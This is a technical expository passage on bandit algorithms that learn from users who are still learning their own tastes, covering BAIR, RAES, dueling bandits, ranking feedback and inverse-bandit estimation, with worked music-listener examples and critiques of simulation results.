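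With $K$ options and $T$ rounds, Liu and Ratliff's algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log(KT)}$, which is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. If the user also departs from the rule in arbitrary ways, but less and less often, the regret bound rises to about $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. These figures aren't directly comparable with 1/δ, because they measure what the service loses, including payments, rather than its chance of naming the wrong option. But they show that how much the service loses while learning from a user who is also learning depends a great deal on what the service can do.

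### How BAIR performs in simulations

Yao and colleagues tested BAIR on simulated users with α = 1 and ρ between 1 and 2. For each setting, they generated 1,000 problems by drawing true utilities from a normal distribution and adjusting the best option so that its utility was 0.5 higher than the next best.

They compared BAIR with three other methods. The first, Track-and-Stop, described above, ran on the user's answers even though its guarantees assume independent rewards from fixed distributions. The second, EXP3, is a bandit algorithm that makes no assumption about how rewards are generated. The third offered every option equally often. EXP3 and the equal-offer method ran for as long as BAIR did on average, then selected the option with the most acceptances.

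| Options | Allowed error | Offers, BAIR | Offers, Track-and-Stop | Correct, BAIR | Correct, Track-and-Stop | Correct, EXP3 | Correct, equal offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 2,113 | 3,107 | 100% | 96.6% | 40.8% | 22.9% |
| 20 | 1% | 4,017 | 3,223 | 100% | 94.7% | 73.7% | 47.6% |
| 100 | 10% | 10,449 | 16,523 | 100% | 96.5% | 40.0% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 1% | 20,344 | 27,548 | 100% | 93.0% | 72.5% | 13.0% |

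BAIR found the best option every time in these four settings. Track-and-Stop met the 10% error target but took about 50% more offers than BAIR. It missed the 1% target by a wide margin. With 20 options and the 1% target, it finished sooner than BAIR but was wrong more than 5% of the time.

The equal-offers method does poorly partly because of how it picks its winner. This kind of user rejects nothing until she is fairly sure, so several good options can get the same number of acceptances, and the method breaks ties arbitrarily. A method that gave more weight to late rejections would be a stronger baseline.

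Yao and colleagues also tried the other methods with a user who had already been through BAIR's first phase, and these methods did worse than before. With 100 options and a 1% target, equal offers found the best option 9.1% of the time, EXP3 12.5% and Track-and-Stop 18.1%. But the methods didn't use what the first phase had revealed, and equal offers and EXP3 had only as many offers as BAIR's second phase needed, an average of 544 for 100 options. The results show that an experienced user isn't enough if the service doesn't know how to interpret her answers.

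According to Yao and colleagues, the results confirm that the number of offers grows roughly in proportion to 1/δ. For 100 options, that holds only at the strict end. Going from 10% to 2% allowed error raises the number of offers by only about 10%, from 10,449 to 11,528. Halving the allowed error from 2% to 1%, and then again to 0.5%, nearly doubles the number each time, to 20,344 and 40,246. This growth is also built in, because BAIR's first phase lasts for $2K/\delta$ acceptances whether or not the user needs them. (In some other settings, most of them with few options, the reported average for both phases together is shorter than the first phase alone should be. With 20 options and δ = 0.5%, for example, it is 7,827 offers, when the first phase should take 8,000 acceptances. Those averages are unreliable.)

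Shortening the first phase is a better test of whether it needs to be so long. Yao and colleagues did this for users with α = 0.8, 100 options and a 1% target.

| Acceptances in first phase | Total offers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| about 238,000 (the full formula) | 238,579 | 100% |
| about 5,600 | 8,900 | 99.9% |
| about 2,100 | 8,660 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 8,395 | 98.0% |

On these random problems, a service could have met its target with fewer than 5% of the offers. It would still have needed at least some of the first phase, because 100 acceptances, one for each option, gave twice the allowed error.

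This is consistent with the lower bound, which concerns the hardest problem a service might face. A service that knows roughly how its listeners' tastes are distributed can accept a guarantee that holds on average and save a lot of time. Yao and colleagues suggest tuning the length of the first phase on validation data, but this requires some users whose best option the service already knows, and it can't get those from accept and reject decisions alone.

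Another test used a less orderly user, who ignored her intervals in 10% of decisions and accepted or rejected at random. A single rejection was then weak evidence even late in the process, so the service dropped an option only after $m = 2\log(K/\delta)$ rejections in the second phase. With 100 options and a 5% error target, this version of BAIR was right 96.5% of the time after 14,393 offers, and Track-and-Stop was right 93.0% of the time after 25,321. With 20 options, the two were almost equally accurate (97.4% and 97.0%), but BAIR needed 3,062 offers and Track-and-Stop needed 10,097.

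Yao and colleagues' argument that a large enough $m$ preserves BAIR's guarantee has a gap. This user randomly rejects even her favourite about once in every 20 offers, so her favourite will reach any fixed number of rejections if the second phase lasts long enough. For 20 options and a 5% target, $m$ is 12, which her favourite reaches after about 240 offers. The second phase can take longer than that when two options are very close. A rule based on each option's rejection rate, rather than its number of rejections, would be safer.

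### Would real people behave like this?

All of these users were simulated, and they followed the rule the algorithm assumes, apart from the deliberate noise. Yao and colleagues support their model with studies of human exploration, but the match is loose. For example, they cite Zhang and Yu's bandit experiment as evidence that people track their confidence in each option and eliminate the bad ones. But none of the decision rules that Zhang and Yu compared eliminates options by their confidence intervals, and the best fit came from assuming that people expect the options to change.

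That expectation affects how many more offers are needed. As old results lose weight, a listener's opinion of an option she hasn't tried recently drifts back towards what she would expect of any option, so she would give jazz a second chance after a few other pieces rather than thousands. But her later judgments would rest on only the last few pieces, so she might never become reliable enough for a service to trust a single rejection.

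More recent evidence also suggests that people don't judge the options one at a time. In *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity*, D'Ambrogio, Grohn and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to decide which of two patches contained more red dots, after uncovering as many dots as they liked. What people chose to uncover depended mainly on how much they had seen of one patch relative to the other, and a model based on this balance predicted their choices better than a UCB-type rule. The lower bound requires a person who would listen to a thousand pieces of folk after a single piece of jazz, which someone with the same habit in music would not do. However, counting dots is very different from finding out what one enjoys, and the participants lost only time by looking.

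The length of the first phase also depends on α, which the service would have to know. If the service assumes that α is 2 when α is really 1, then with five options and a 1% target it stops after 32 acceptances instead of 1,000, and the bound on its chance of error is 32%.

Measuring α beforehand may not help much. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave people three standard bandit tasks and retested 175 of them six weeks later. They estimated how strongly each person sought out uncertain options, a quantity similar to α. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, agreement between the two sessions was 0.51 in two of the tasks and 0.30 in the third. Correlations between tasks ranged from 0.12 to 0.39. In the task where the rewards kept drifting, people on average avoided uncertain options. A service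 could therefore misjudge a listener's α in music even after measuring it carefully in films. No first phase is long enough if the listener never retries what she has rejected.

BAIR also requires the listener's tastes to stay the same over thousands of offers. Its first phase may change them, because it keeps offering the same kind of music until she rejects it. In the comics experiment described earlier, reading one series at a time lowered some of the ratings. A listener who rejects jazz after forty pieces in a row may only want a change, but BAIR's user model cannot represent that.

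## Can a system learn from a learning person when the options are too many to try?

BAIR, the algorithm in the last section, has to offer every option at least once, which is impractical for a catalogue of millions of tracks. Yao and colleagues' 2022 model avoids this by assuming that the system can describe every track by a short list of features. The listener can then apply what she learns from one track to similar ones, and the system only has to work out how much she cares about each feature.

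### Two offers at a time

Suppose two numbers describe a track: how acoustic it is (from −1 for fully electronic to 1 for fully acoustic) and how fast it is (from −1 to 1). The listener's true utility is a weighted sum of the two,

$$\theta_*^\top a = 0.8 \times \text{acoustic} + 0.6 \times \text{fast},$$

where $a$ is the track's list of features and $\theta_*$ is her list of weights. If the catalogue fills the disc of radius 1, the best track for her has features (0.8, 0.6) and a utility of 1. She doesn't know her weights and acts on a current estimate of them, $\theta_t$.

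In each round the system offers two tracks. She plays one, experiences a reward and updates her estimate. The system sees only which one she played.

This differs from accepting or rejecting a single offer in two ways. The system always knows what the alternative was, because it chose the alternative. And the listener always hears something, so she can't stop learning by turning everything down.

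Her choices don't determine the overall size of her weights, since doubling both would change none of her answers. Yao and colleagues therefore fix the length of $\theta_*$ at 1 and estimate only its direction. The direction is enough to find the best track and the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between tracks. A fully acoustic track beats a neutral one by 0.8 and a very fast one beats it by 0.6, a ratio of 4 to 3. But this cardinal information depends on the assumption that utility is a weighted sum. If her utility were the cube of that sum, she would make the same choice from every pair, but the ratio would be 64 to 27.

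### How fast the listener has to learn

The model doesn't say how she learns. It only limits how wrong she can be, given what she has heard. A matrix $V_t$ records her experience by adding up $aa^\top$ for every track she has played, plus a term $V_0$ for what she heard before she joined the service. Her estimate has to satisfy

$$\|\theta_* - \theta_t\|_{V_t} \le c\,t^{\gamma} g(\delta)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $g(\delta)$ grows as δ shrinks. The left-hand side measures her error, with more weight on the directions she knows well. If she has heard the equivalent of $n$ full-strength tracks along some direction, her error in that direction is at most $c\,t^\gamma g(\delta)/\sqrt n$.

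When she compares two tracks, she gives each a score of

$$\theta_t^\top a + \beta\,\|a\|_{V_t^{-1}}, \qquad |\beta| \le c\,t^{\gamma}.$$

The factor $\|a\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ is large for tracks unlike anything she has played. A positive β makes her curious about such tracks, and a negative β makes her wary of them. β can change arbitrarily from one round to the next, and even between the two tracks on offer.

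Yao and colleagues call a listener who stays within both limits *(c, γ)-rational*, where γ bounds how slowly her estimates converge and how erratically she explores. If her listening covers all directions about equally, her error shrinks at least as fast as $t^{\gamma - 1/2}$. After 10,000 rounds, that factor is 0.01 for γ = 0, 0.1 for γ = 0.25, and 1 for γ = 0.5, so in the last case she may have learned nothing. A listener would qualify for any γ above 0 if she followed LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm that fits the weights by regression and adds a bonus for unfamiliar options.

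### Cutting the disc

In the first case, the listener knows her weights. The system starts with the whole disc as the region where $\theta_*$ could be. It offers her a choice between a fully electronic track, (−1, 0), and a fully acoustic one, (1, 0), and she picks the acoustic one. Her weight on "acoustic" must therefore be positive, which rules out the left half of the disc.

The system then replaces the remaining half-disc with the smallest ellipse that covers it. This ellipse is centred at (0.33, 0) and extends a little past the cut, so it has 77% of the disc's area rather than 50%. The next question cuts the ellipse along the line from the origin through its centre, and the process repeats. The table gives directions as angles from "fully acoustic" towards "very fast", with her true weights at 37°.

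| Question | She picks | Directions still possible |
|---|---|---|
| electronic or acoustic | acoustic | −90° to 90° |
| slow or fast | fast | 0° to 90° |
| fast electronic or slow acoustic | slow acoustic | 0° to 49° |
| fast and slightly electronic, or slow and slightly acoustic | fast and slightly electronic | 22° to 49° |

With two features, halving the angle each time would work as well. Ellipsoids become useful in higher dimensions, where the exact region gets more complicated with every answer but an ellipsoid can always be described by a centre and a matrix. This *ellipsoid method* comes from linear programming, where it was used to prove that computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time.

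More features create a difficulty that the flat picture hides. An ellipsoid can have almost no volume and still be as wide as a pancake, leaving many directions open. Yao and colleagues therefore choose each question from the plane of the ellipsoid's two longest axes, at right angles to the line from the origin to its centre. The ellipsoid then shrinks into a needle that points along $\theta_*$. After $T$ questions about $d$ features, the error in the weights is at most

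$$2\sqrt{d-1}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{d} - \frac{T}{2d^2}\right),$$

so an error of ε takes on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ questions. For an error of 0.01, the formula gives 320 questions with five features and about 5,500 with twenty. The size of the catalogue doesn't appear in it. (Counting bits suggests that five features need at least about 27 answers, so the method is far from the theoretical minimum. Its advantage is that each step is easy to compute.)

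### Preparing the listener to answer

A listener who is still learning her tastes gives less reliable answers. If she picks fast over slow when she has hardly heard any fast music, the system can conclude only that her true weight on speed isn't far below zero, not that it's positive. The limits on her error determine how far below zero the weight could be.

RAES, short for "Noise-Robust Active Ellipsoid Search", moves each cut back by this margin. If the margin is 0.3 in the first disc, her answer rules out only weights on speed below −0.3, and a smaller ellipse can still cover what is left. If the margin is 0.6, the smallest ellipse that covers what is left is the original disc, so her answer is useless. In $d$ dimensions, a cut shrinks the ellipsoid only if the margin is less than $1/d$ of the ellipsoid's half-width, measured perpendicular to the cut.

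In each round, RAES does one of three things:

1. **Cut.** It works out the best question and the margin. If the margin is at most $1/(kd)$ of the half-width, for a chosen $k$ slightly above 1, it asks the question and shrinks the ellipsoid.
2. **Explore.** If the margin is too large, it finds the direction the listener knows best, $v_1$, and the one she knows least, $v_d$, and offers a pair proportional to $\tfrac45 v_1 \pm \tfrac35 v_d$. It ignores her answer.
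3. **Exploit.** After a set number of rounds, $T_0$, it offers the track that looks best under its estimate, in both slots, for the rest of the time.

The exploring step is clever. A listener who knows acoustic music well but has little sense of speed gets a fast acoustic track and a slow acoustic track. Whichever she plays, she learns about speed, because in a linear model a slow track is as informative about that weight as a fast one. (The proof puts the larger weight, 4/5, on the unfamiliar direction instead. Both versions work once she knows one direction much better than the other.)

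As the ellipsoid shrinks, a margin of the same size takes up a larger share of it, so her answers have to keep getting better. For a listener with γ = 0, halving the margin requires four times as much experience. The system can track this experience because it sees everything she plays, though not how much she enjoyed it. It also needs a cautious guess at what she knew beforehand, and upper limits on her $c$ and γ.

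This control over her experience is the main reason the 1/δ factor from learning with single offers doesn't reappear. With single offers, one dull piece of jazz could keep the listener away from jazz for thousands of rounds, but here the system can always arrange for her to hear more along a neglected direction. For a listener who learns by regression, $g(\delta)$ is about $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$, which grows very slowly as δ shrinks. This depends on her having to play one of the two tracks, whereas a real listener who likes neither can close the app.

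### What the learning costs

Yao and colleagues measure regret by adding up how far both offered tracks fall short of the best one. A cutting question in the disc offers two opposite tracks. Their utilities cancel out, so the question adds exactly 2 to the regret.

The length of the preparation, $T_0$, involves a trade-off. Preparing costs regret in proportion to $T_0$. Afterwards, the error in the estimated weights is of order $d^2 T_0^{\gamma-1/2}$, and each remaining round costs about the square of that, because on a curved set of tracks a slightly wrong direction leads to a track that is almost as good. Over $T$ rounds, the total is roughly

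$$T_0 + T\,d^4\,T_0^{2\gamma - 1}.$$

Yao and colleagues replace $T_0^{2\gamma}$ with the larger $T^{2\gamma}$ and choose $T_0$ of order $d^2T^{1/2+\gamma}$, which gives regret of the same order, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no system can guarantee regret below about $(d-1)\sqrt T$, because otherwise its method would beat a known limit for ordinary bandit problems with visible rewards.

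| γ | Her error shrinks like | RAES's regret grows like | If $T$ is 100 times longer, that is multiplied by | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $t^{-1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | 10 | $T^{1/2}$ |
| 0.25 | $t^{-1/4}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | 32 | $T^{1/2}$ |
| 0.5 | it may not shrink | $T$ | 100 | $T^{1/2}$ |

When γ = 0, the two bounds match, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor of about $d$. The system then does about as well over time as if it had observed the rewards.

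At γ = 0.5, learning can fail completely. A listener who always believes her weights are (0.6, 0.8), when they are really (0.8, 0.6), gives the same answers as someone whose weights really are (0.6, 0.8), so the system can't serve both well. If it trusts her answers, it eventually offers her a track worth 0.96 instead of 1 in every round. The true minimum at γ = 0.5 is therefore proportional to $T$, although the theorem gives only $\sqrt T$.

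Yao and colleagues leave open what the best possible regret is between these extremes. The gap can be made narrower than the one between their bounds. A listener whose estimate stays wrong by $T^{\gamma-1/2}$ throughout is still (c, γ)-rational, and by the same argument she forces regret of order $T^{2\gamma}$, which is more than $\sqrt T$ once γ exceeds 0.25. Choosing $T_0$ to minimise the expression above, without the replacement, also lowers the upper bound to order $T^{1/(2-2\gamma)}$ for a fixed number of features. At γ = 0.25 that is $T^{0.67}$ instead of $T^{0.75}$. At γ = 0.4 the two new bounds put the best possible exponent between 0.80 and 0.83, compared with between 0.5 and 0.9 for the published bounds.

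The constants are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the guarantee. With five features, γ = 0, $c$ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the upper bound in the proof is more than 190,000, but even the worst possible system would have a regret of only 40,000.

The theorem also needs a very dense catalogue. RAES chooses particular points in the space of features and uses the nearest available tracks. In a space of radius 1, the guarantee for the exploring step requires some track within 0.053 of every point. That takes at least 2.3 million tracks for five features and about $10^{25}$ for twenty. The theorem therefore requires a catalogue that is too large to try, and with twenty features only a system that creates its items to order could meet the condition.

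### Simulated listeners

Yao and colleagues tested RAES only on simulated listeners with random weights. In the first test, with five features and 10,000 rounds, including 1,500 of preparation, the plotted regret stayed below about 3,000. A system that kept asking cutting questions would have reached 20,000. Less prior experience raised the regret only a little. Regret also rose with γ between 0 and 0.3, as expected. This doesn't confirm the $T^{1/2+\gamma}$ growth, contrary to what Yao and colleagues say, because a test with a single value of $T$ can't show how regret depends on $T$.

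They also compared RAES with three methods for *dueling bandits*, the standard name for problems in which the system learns from comparisons between pairs:

- Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent keeps a current favourite, compares it with a nearby track and moves towards the winner.
- Doubler compares tracks from a fixed distribution with tracks that an ordinary bandit algorithm picks.
- Sparring sets two bandit algorithms against each other.

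With five features, the periods ran from 5,000 to 80,000 rounds. One group of listeners started with plenty of experience in every direction ($V_0$ had 100 in each), and another started with very uneven experience (from 100 in one direction down to 1 in another). RAES had the lowest regret overall with both groups. Doubler and Sparring failed because the bandit algorithms inside them assume independent noise, and a learning listener's mistakes depend on what she has heard. Gradient descent worked adequately for the experienced listeners but did much worse with the uneven ones, since it has no way to fill the gaps in their experience. Its disadvantage grew when γ rose from 0 to 0.2.

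With twenty features, RAES needed longer to show its advantage, and the periods ran from 100,000 to 1.6 million rounds. Its preparation took $0.25\,d^2\sqrt T$ rounds, or about 32,000 in the 100,000-round period, which is more test questions than any listener would put up with.

These results support the idea that a system should prepare its users, but they are weak evidence for RAES in particular. The three rivals were not designed for users who are still learning, and a fairer test would have given them a preparation phase too. Each result is an average of 10 runs on the same set of true weights. The simulated listeners drew their β at random, while the theory allows for much more difficult behaviour.

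### Tastes with a peak

A weighted sum can't describe someone who likes moderately fast music best, because if a little more speed raises the sum, a lot more raises it further. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) study a user whose utility is an unknown function with a single peak. When she chooses between two items, she is more likely to pick the one that seems better to her. In round $t$, she misjudges the difference between them by at most a constant times $t^{\rho-1}$, so her errors shrink over time, whatever the system offers.

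Their algorithm has regret of order $d\max\{\sqrt T, T^\rho\}$, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a lower bound of the same order that holds even if the system knows ρ. An error that shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$ corresponds to ρ = 0.75, so the regret grows like $T^{0.75}$, the same exponent that Yao and colleagues give for γ = 0.25. This order also matches recent lower bounds for adversaries who may corrupt the answers at any time, so Cheng and colleagues cautiously suggest that a user who improves may be no easier to learn from than one who doesn't.

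Their lower bound doesn't carry over to the linear model. Near a peak, items are almost equally good, and a small error is enough to hide which is better. Questions about very different items don't help much if the peak can have any shape, but they do in the linear model, because the same few weights determine every item's value.

### Rankings of what she has tried

The listener could also rank several options at once. In *Bandits with Ranking Feedback*, Maran, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) study a learner who sees a ranking of the options based on past trials, but no numbers. A ranking by each option's average reward so far is a ranking of what this report calls current estimates. Maran and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve the best possible regret both on each particular problem and in the worst case. If an adversary sets the rewards, regret can grow in proportion to time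 under any algorithm.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, look more closely at utilities that change arbitrarily over time. They find that it matters whether people rank options by how good they are now or by how good they have been on average. Suppose jazz beats folk by 1 point on two evenings out of three and loses on the third by either 1 point or 10. The rankings for each evening are the same in both cases, but jazz is better on average in the first and folk in the second. Liu and colleagues prove that if such rankings are fairly consistent, no algorithm can avoid regret proportional to $T$.

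Rankings of averages avoid this problem as long as they contain some randomness, because occasional inconsistency shows how close two options are, as it did with the listener who sometimes skipped folk. In the model, a temperature τ sets how random the rankings are, and the error bound for utilities estimated from rankings contains the factor $\tau(e^{1/\tau}+1)^2$. This factor is about 14 at τ = 1 and 44 at τ = 10, but over 48 million at τ = 0.1.

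Liu and colleagues achieve regret that grows more slowly than $T$, however the utilities change, when τ is constant and the rankings compare the averages of all the options. But the listener would have to experience and rank every option in every round. If she tries only what the system offers, their guarantee requires the total change in utilities over $T$ rounds to grow more slowly than $T^{1/3}$. That condition can fail even if her tastes are fixed, because every new track counts as a change when individual tracks vary in quality.

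## Can watching someone learn show how much better one option is than another?

So far, the listener's learning has mostly made her choices harder to interpret. But it can also show how much more she likes one option than another, which her choices may never show once she has finished learning. A perfectly consistent listener who picks her own music and already knows that jazz is her favourite plays it every time, however much or little she likes folk. A listener who is still finding out plays both for a while and then gives up folk. The closer she comes to liking them equally, the longer she takes to be sure, so the time she takes to give up folk is evidence of how much more she likes jazz.

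In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether an observer could work out what someone is trying to achieve "by observation during, rather than after, learning". *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is possible in a bandit problem if the observer knows how the person learns.

### What the observer has to estimate

In one version of the inverse bandit problem, the observer sees which option a learner picks in each of $T$ rounds, but not her rewards, and has to estimate the true utility of every option. Chan and colleagues set up the problem in much the same way, taking the person's strategy as given, and then also consider how to help the learner.

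Adding 2 points to every utility would not change the learner's choices, so Guo and colleagues let the observer know the best option's utility, but not which option it is. The observer then estimates how far each of the others falls short. For the learners they study, an observer can rank the options just by counting how often the learner picks each one, but estimating the sizes of the gaps is harder.

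Their first result is a limit that applies to every observer and every way of learning. Put the true utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, let them lie between 1/4 and 3/4, and let each reward be 0 or 1. If the learner tries option $i$ an average of $E[n_i]$ times, there is always a second, similar problem such that the expected error is at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{E[n_i]}},\,1\right)$$

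in one of the two.

Two learning problems can be identical except that option $i$ is slightly better in one of them. Only the rewards from that option can tell the two problems apart, and small differences take many rewards to detect. For example, distinguishing a 30% chance of a good techno track from a 35% chance takes about 950 tracks if the answer has to be right 95% of the time. A listener who gives up techno after 17 tracks can't know its utility that precisely, and neither can anyone who watches her, even if they see all the rewards.

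The factor of 1/16 makes the bound rather weak in practice. For an option that the learner tries 100 times, the bound is 0.006, whereas the average of 100 such rewards is typically off by about 0.04. The square root matters more, because it means that halving the error requires four times as many tries.

### Reading a gap from the moment she gives up

Guo and colleagues then show how to get close to this limit. Their simplest learner uses *successive elimination*. She plays all the remaining options in turn, keeps an average for each, and permanently drops any option whose confidence interval lies entirely below that of the option with the highest average.

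Suppose the listener plans to hear 5,000 pieces, and her rewards scatter by 2 points as before. After $n$ pieces of a genre, her interval reaches

$$C(n) = 2\sqrt{\frac{2\log 5000}{n}} \approx \frac{8.26}{\sqrt n}$$

points to either side of the average. She has heard every remaining genre equally often, so she drops one when its average is $2C(n)$ below the best. An observer can work backwards from this rule:

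1. Take the genre she plays most often as her favourite.
2. For each other genre, find the last time she played it, and count how many pieces of it she had heard by then.
3. Just before that last piece, the difference between the two averages was still too small for her to drop the genre. Just after it, the difference was large enough. It must therefore have been close to $2C(n)$.
4. Use $2C(n)$, or about $16.5/\sqrt n$ points, as the estimate of the gap.

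If her averages equal the true utilities (7 for jazz, 6 for folk and 3 for techno), she gives up techno after 17 pieces and folk after 273. Without seeing any rewards, the observer calculates $16.5/\sqrt{17} \approx 4$ and $16.5/\sqrt{273} \approx 1$, which are the correct gaps between jazz and techno and between jazz and folk.

In reality her averages include some luck, which carries over into the observer's estimate. The observer recovers the difference between her averages when she gives up, and this is close to the difference in true utility only because she has listened for long enough. After 273 pieces of each, the difference between her averages for jazz and folk has a standard error of 0.17 points. Guo and colleagues prove that their estimator's error is within a logarithmic factor of the limit, so the observer does nearly as well as someone who had read her diary.

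The same idea works for a learner who compares the upper ends of her intervals, as UCB does. She never drops an option for good, but when she plays folk and then goes back to jazz, the two upper ends must have been about equal, so the difference between her averages is roughly the difference between the half-widths. If she has heard 4,945 jazz pieces and 55 folk pieces at the last such switch, the half-widths are 0.12 and 1.11, so her average for folk is about 1 point lower than her average for jazz.

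### Why good choices reveal less

The UCB listener wastes less time on folk than the listener who eliminates genres, so she reveals less about it. She hears only 55 folk pieces, which raises the standard error from 0.17 to 0.27 points.

Guo and colleagues also vary how much the learner explores by widening her intervals. The table shows two of their settings applied to the listener who eliminates genres, assuming that only jazz and folk are available and that her average for each equals its true utility.

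| Width of her intervals | Pieces of folk before she gives it up | Enjoyment lost to folk (points) | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 273 | 273 | 0.17 |
| 1.4 times as wide | 552 | 552 | 0.12 |
| 1.9 times as wide | 948 | 948 | 0.09 |

With two options, the observer's lowest achievable error is proportional to $\sqrt{\text{gap}/\text{regret}}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving this error therefore requires the listener to lose four times as much enjoyment.

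For a listener with standard intervals, more time hardly improves the estimates. She gives up techno much sooner than folk, but its gap is much larger, so the estimates for both are off by about 17% of the gap. That percentage falls only like $1/\sqrt{\log T}$, so halving it would take $5000^4$ pieces of music, or more than 600 trillion. Guo and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the truth, but they do so too slowly to be of much use to a music service.

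### Learners who give nothing away

The timing is informative only if it depends on the rewards. Guo and colleagues give the example of a learner who explores on a fixed schedule, which bandit researchers call *explore-then-commit*. She might play 100 pieces each of jazz, folk and techno, regardless of how much she likes them, and then play the genre with the highest average for the rest of the 5,000 pieces. After the first 300 pieces, she can estimate the gaps between genres with a standard error of 0.28 points. But her log would look the same whether techno was 4 points worse than jazz or half a point worse. This is still a reasonable way to learn, since her regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

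A *no-regret* learner does almost as well over time as if she had always picked the best option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from such a learner's choices without assuming anything else about her. In the paper's example, a user explores a range of film genres before deciding that they like thrillers best. An observer who always guesses that the user's last choice is the best option does almost as well as the user. But no method can guarantee anything useful about how much better one option is than another. The proof uses a learner who picks the same option every time, and who has no regret whether the other options are equally good or worthless.

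Two related results concern several learners who affect one another's payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) proves that no-regret learners with slightly different utilities can behave identically. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) considers bidders in an auction, where the analyst can calculate what each bidder would have won and paid with any other bid. The analyst can then narrow a bidder's value to a range, which is wider if the bidder's regret is larger.

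This is the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found, where more regret made the estimates better. Their observer knows the learning rule, and so can learn how close folk is to jazz in utility from every piece of folk the listener plays. When the observer knows only that her regret is small, those pieces might be mistakes, and a larger allowance for mistakes fits more sets of utilities.

An observer who only partly knows the listener's rule can still learn the ratio between two gaps. Suppose the listener's intervals are 1.4 times as wide as the observer thinks. She gives up techno after about 35 pieces and folk after 552, and the observer calculates gaps of 2.8 and 0.7 points instead of 4 and 1. Both are too small, but the ratio is still four to one. Guo and colleagues point out that such ratios often suffice. They give more information than a ranking, and the observer can get them without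 knowing how cautious the listener is, as long as she is equally cautious about every genre.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get positive results from a different assumption, known as *Boltzmann rationality*. The learner picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \hat\mu}$, where $\hat\mu$ is her current estimate and $\beta$ sets how consistently she picks the better options. If her estimates converge on the true utilities, the observer can recover the gap between two options from their long-run shares, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

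$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

Shares of 80% and 20% give a gap of $1.39/\beta$. However, this listener still picks folk 20% of the time after she knows it is worse, so her regret per round never reaches zero. We can infer the size of the gap because her choices stay inconsistent, as we could for the settled listener with noisy choices. Her learning only delays that inference.

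### Tests on simulated learners

Guo and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated learners that followed the assumed rules exactly. The first tests ran for 500 to 5,000 rounds and had two options, with true utilities of 1 and 0.5 and rewards with a standard deviation of 1. The squared error, averaged over 100 runs, roughly halved when the learner's regret doubled, as the theory predicts. In tests with four options, the utilities of the worst options were the hardest to estimate because the learner tried those options least.

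Another test used data from a search for the best way to charge a battery. Each option was a charging protocol, and its reward was the battery's lifetime. There were two temperature settings, and in the one where lifetimes varied more, the protocols' averages ranged from 573 to 1,208 charging cycles. A UCB algorithm chose among 20 protocols, and the estimates of their lifetimes improved as the record of its choices got longer. A further test used data on genes that help the influenza virus replicate. The error for one gene was about the same whether the algorithm chose among 100, 200 or 400 genes.

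This is a more natural use of the method than music. An engineer who inherits a list of past experiments without the results may well know which algorithm chose them. (The results would also be less impressive with a more efficient algorithm. In the battery tests, the intervals were about 3.5 times as wide as the simulation formula would make them for the same scatter, which means much more exploration.)

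For people, the learning rule is much harder to find. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster way to fit learning rules to the choices of people and animals. The basic rule has two unknowns: how quickly the subject learns and how strongly she responds to a reward. But the fit uses both the choices and the rewards, which a laboratory can record, while the music service has only the choices. The service could fit a rule in the laboratory and assume it also holds at home, but Witte and colleagues' retests, described earlier, suggest that measures of how people explore don't carry over well from one task to another.

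### Recovering what the listener believes now

A service may also want to know what the listener currently believes, because her beliefs determine her next choice. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) make a similar distinction for doctors who allocate livers for transplant. They infer both the true value of each feature of a patient and organ, and how much weight doctors gave it over the years. A health authority could then check whether a new guideline had changed what doctors consider important. One of their two methods assumes that doctors update their beliefs on new evidence by the rules of probability, while the other assumes only that behaviour changes smoothly. *IBCB* (2024) deals with learners who update only after a batch of choices. It reduces the inference to a standard optimisation problem, whether the learner's decision rule is deterministic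 or randomised.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, leave the true utilities aside and recover only the learner's current estimates. Their learners choose at random, but in a way that reflects what they believe. The best-known rule of this kind is *Thompson sampling*, in which the learner picks each option with the probability that she thinks it is the best. Petriconi and colleagues use an approximation that is easier to invert. The probability of picking option $i$ is

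$$q_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\mu_i - \kappa}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is her estimate, $\sigma_i$ is how unsure she is of it, and $\kappa$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The function $\Phi$ is the bell-curve probability from earlier sections. It is one of several possible "links" between estimates and choices.

The observer can calculate $\sigma_i$ without seeing any rewards. For a learner with normally distributed beliefs, it depends only on how unsure she was at the start, how much rewards scatter and how often she has tried the option. If the first two are both 1, then $\sigma_i$ is 0.5 after three tries. The observer can therefore solve for the estimates, and $\kappa$ cancels out of the difference:

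$$\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2 = \sigma_1\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \sigma_2\Phi^{-1}(q_2).$$

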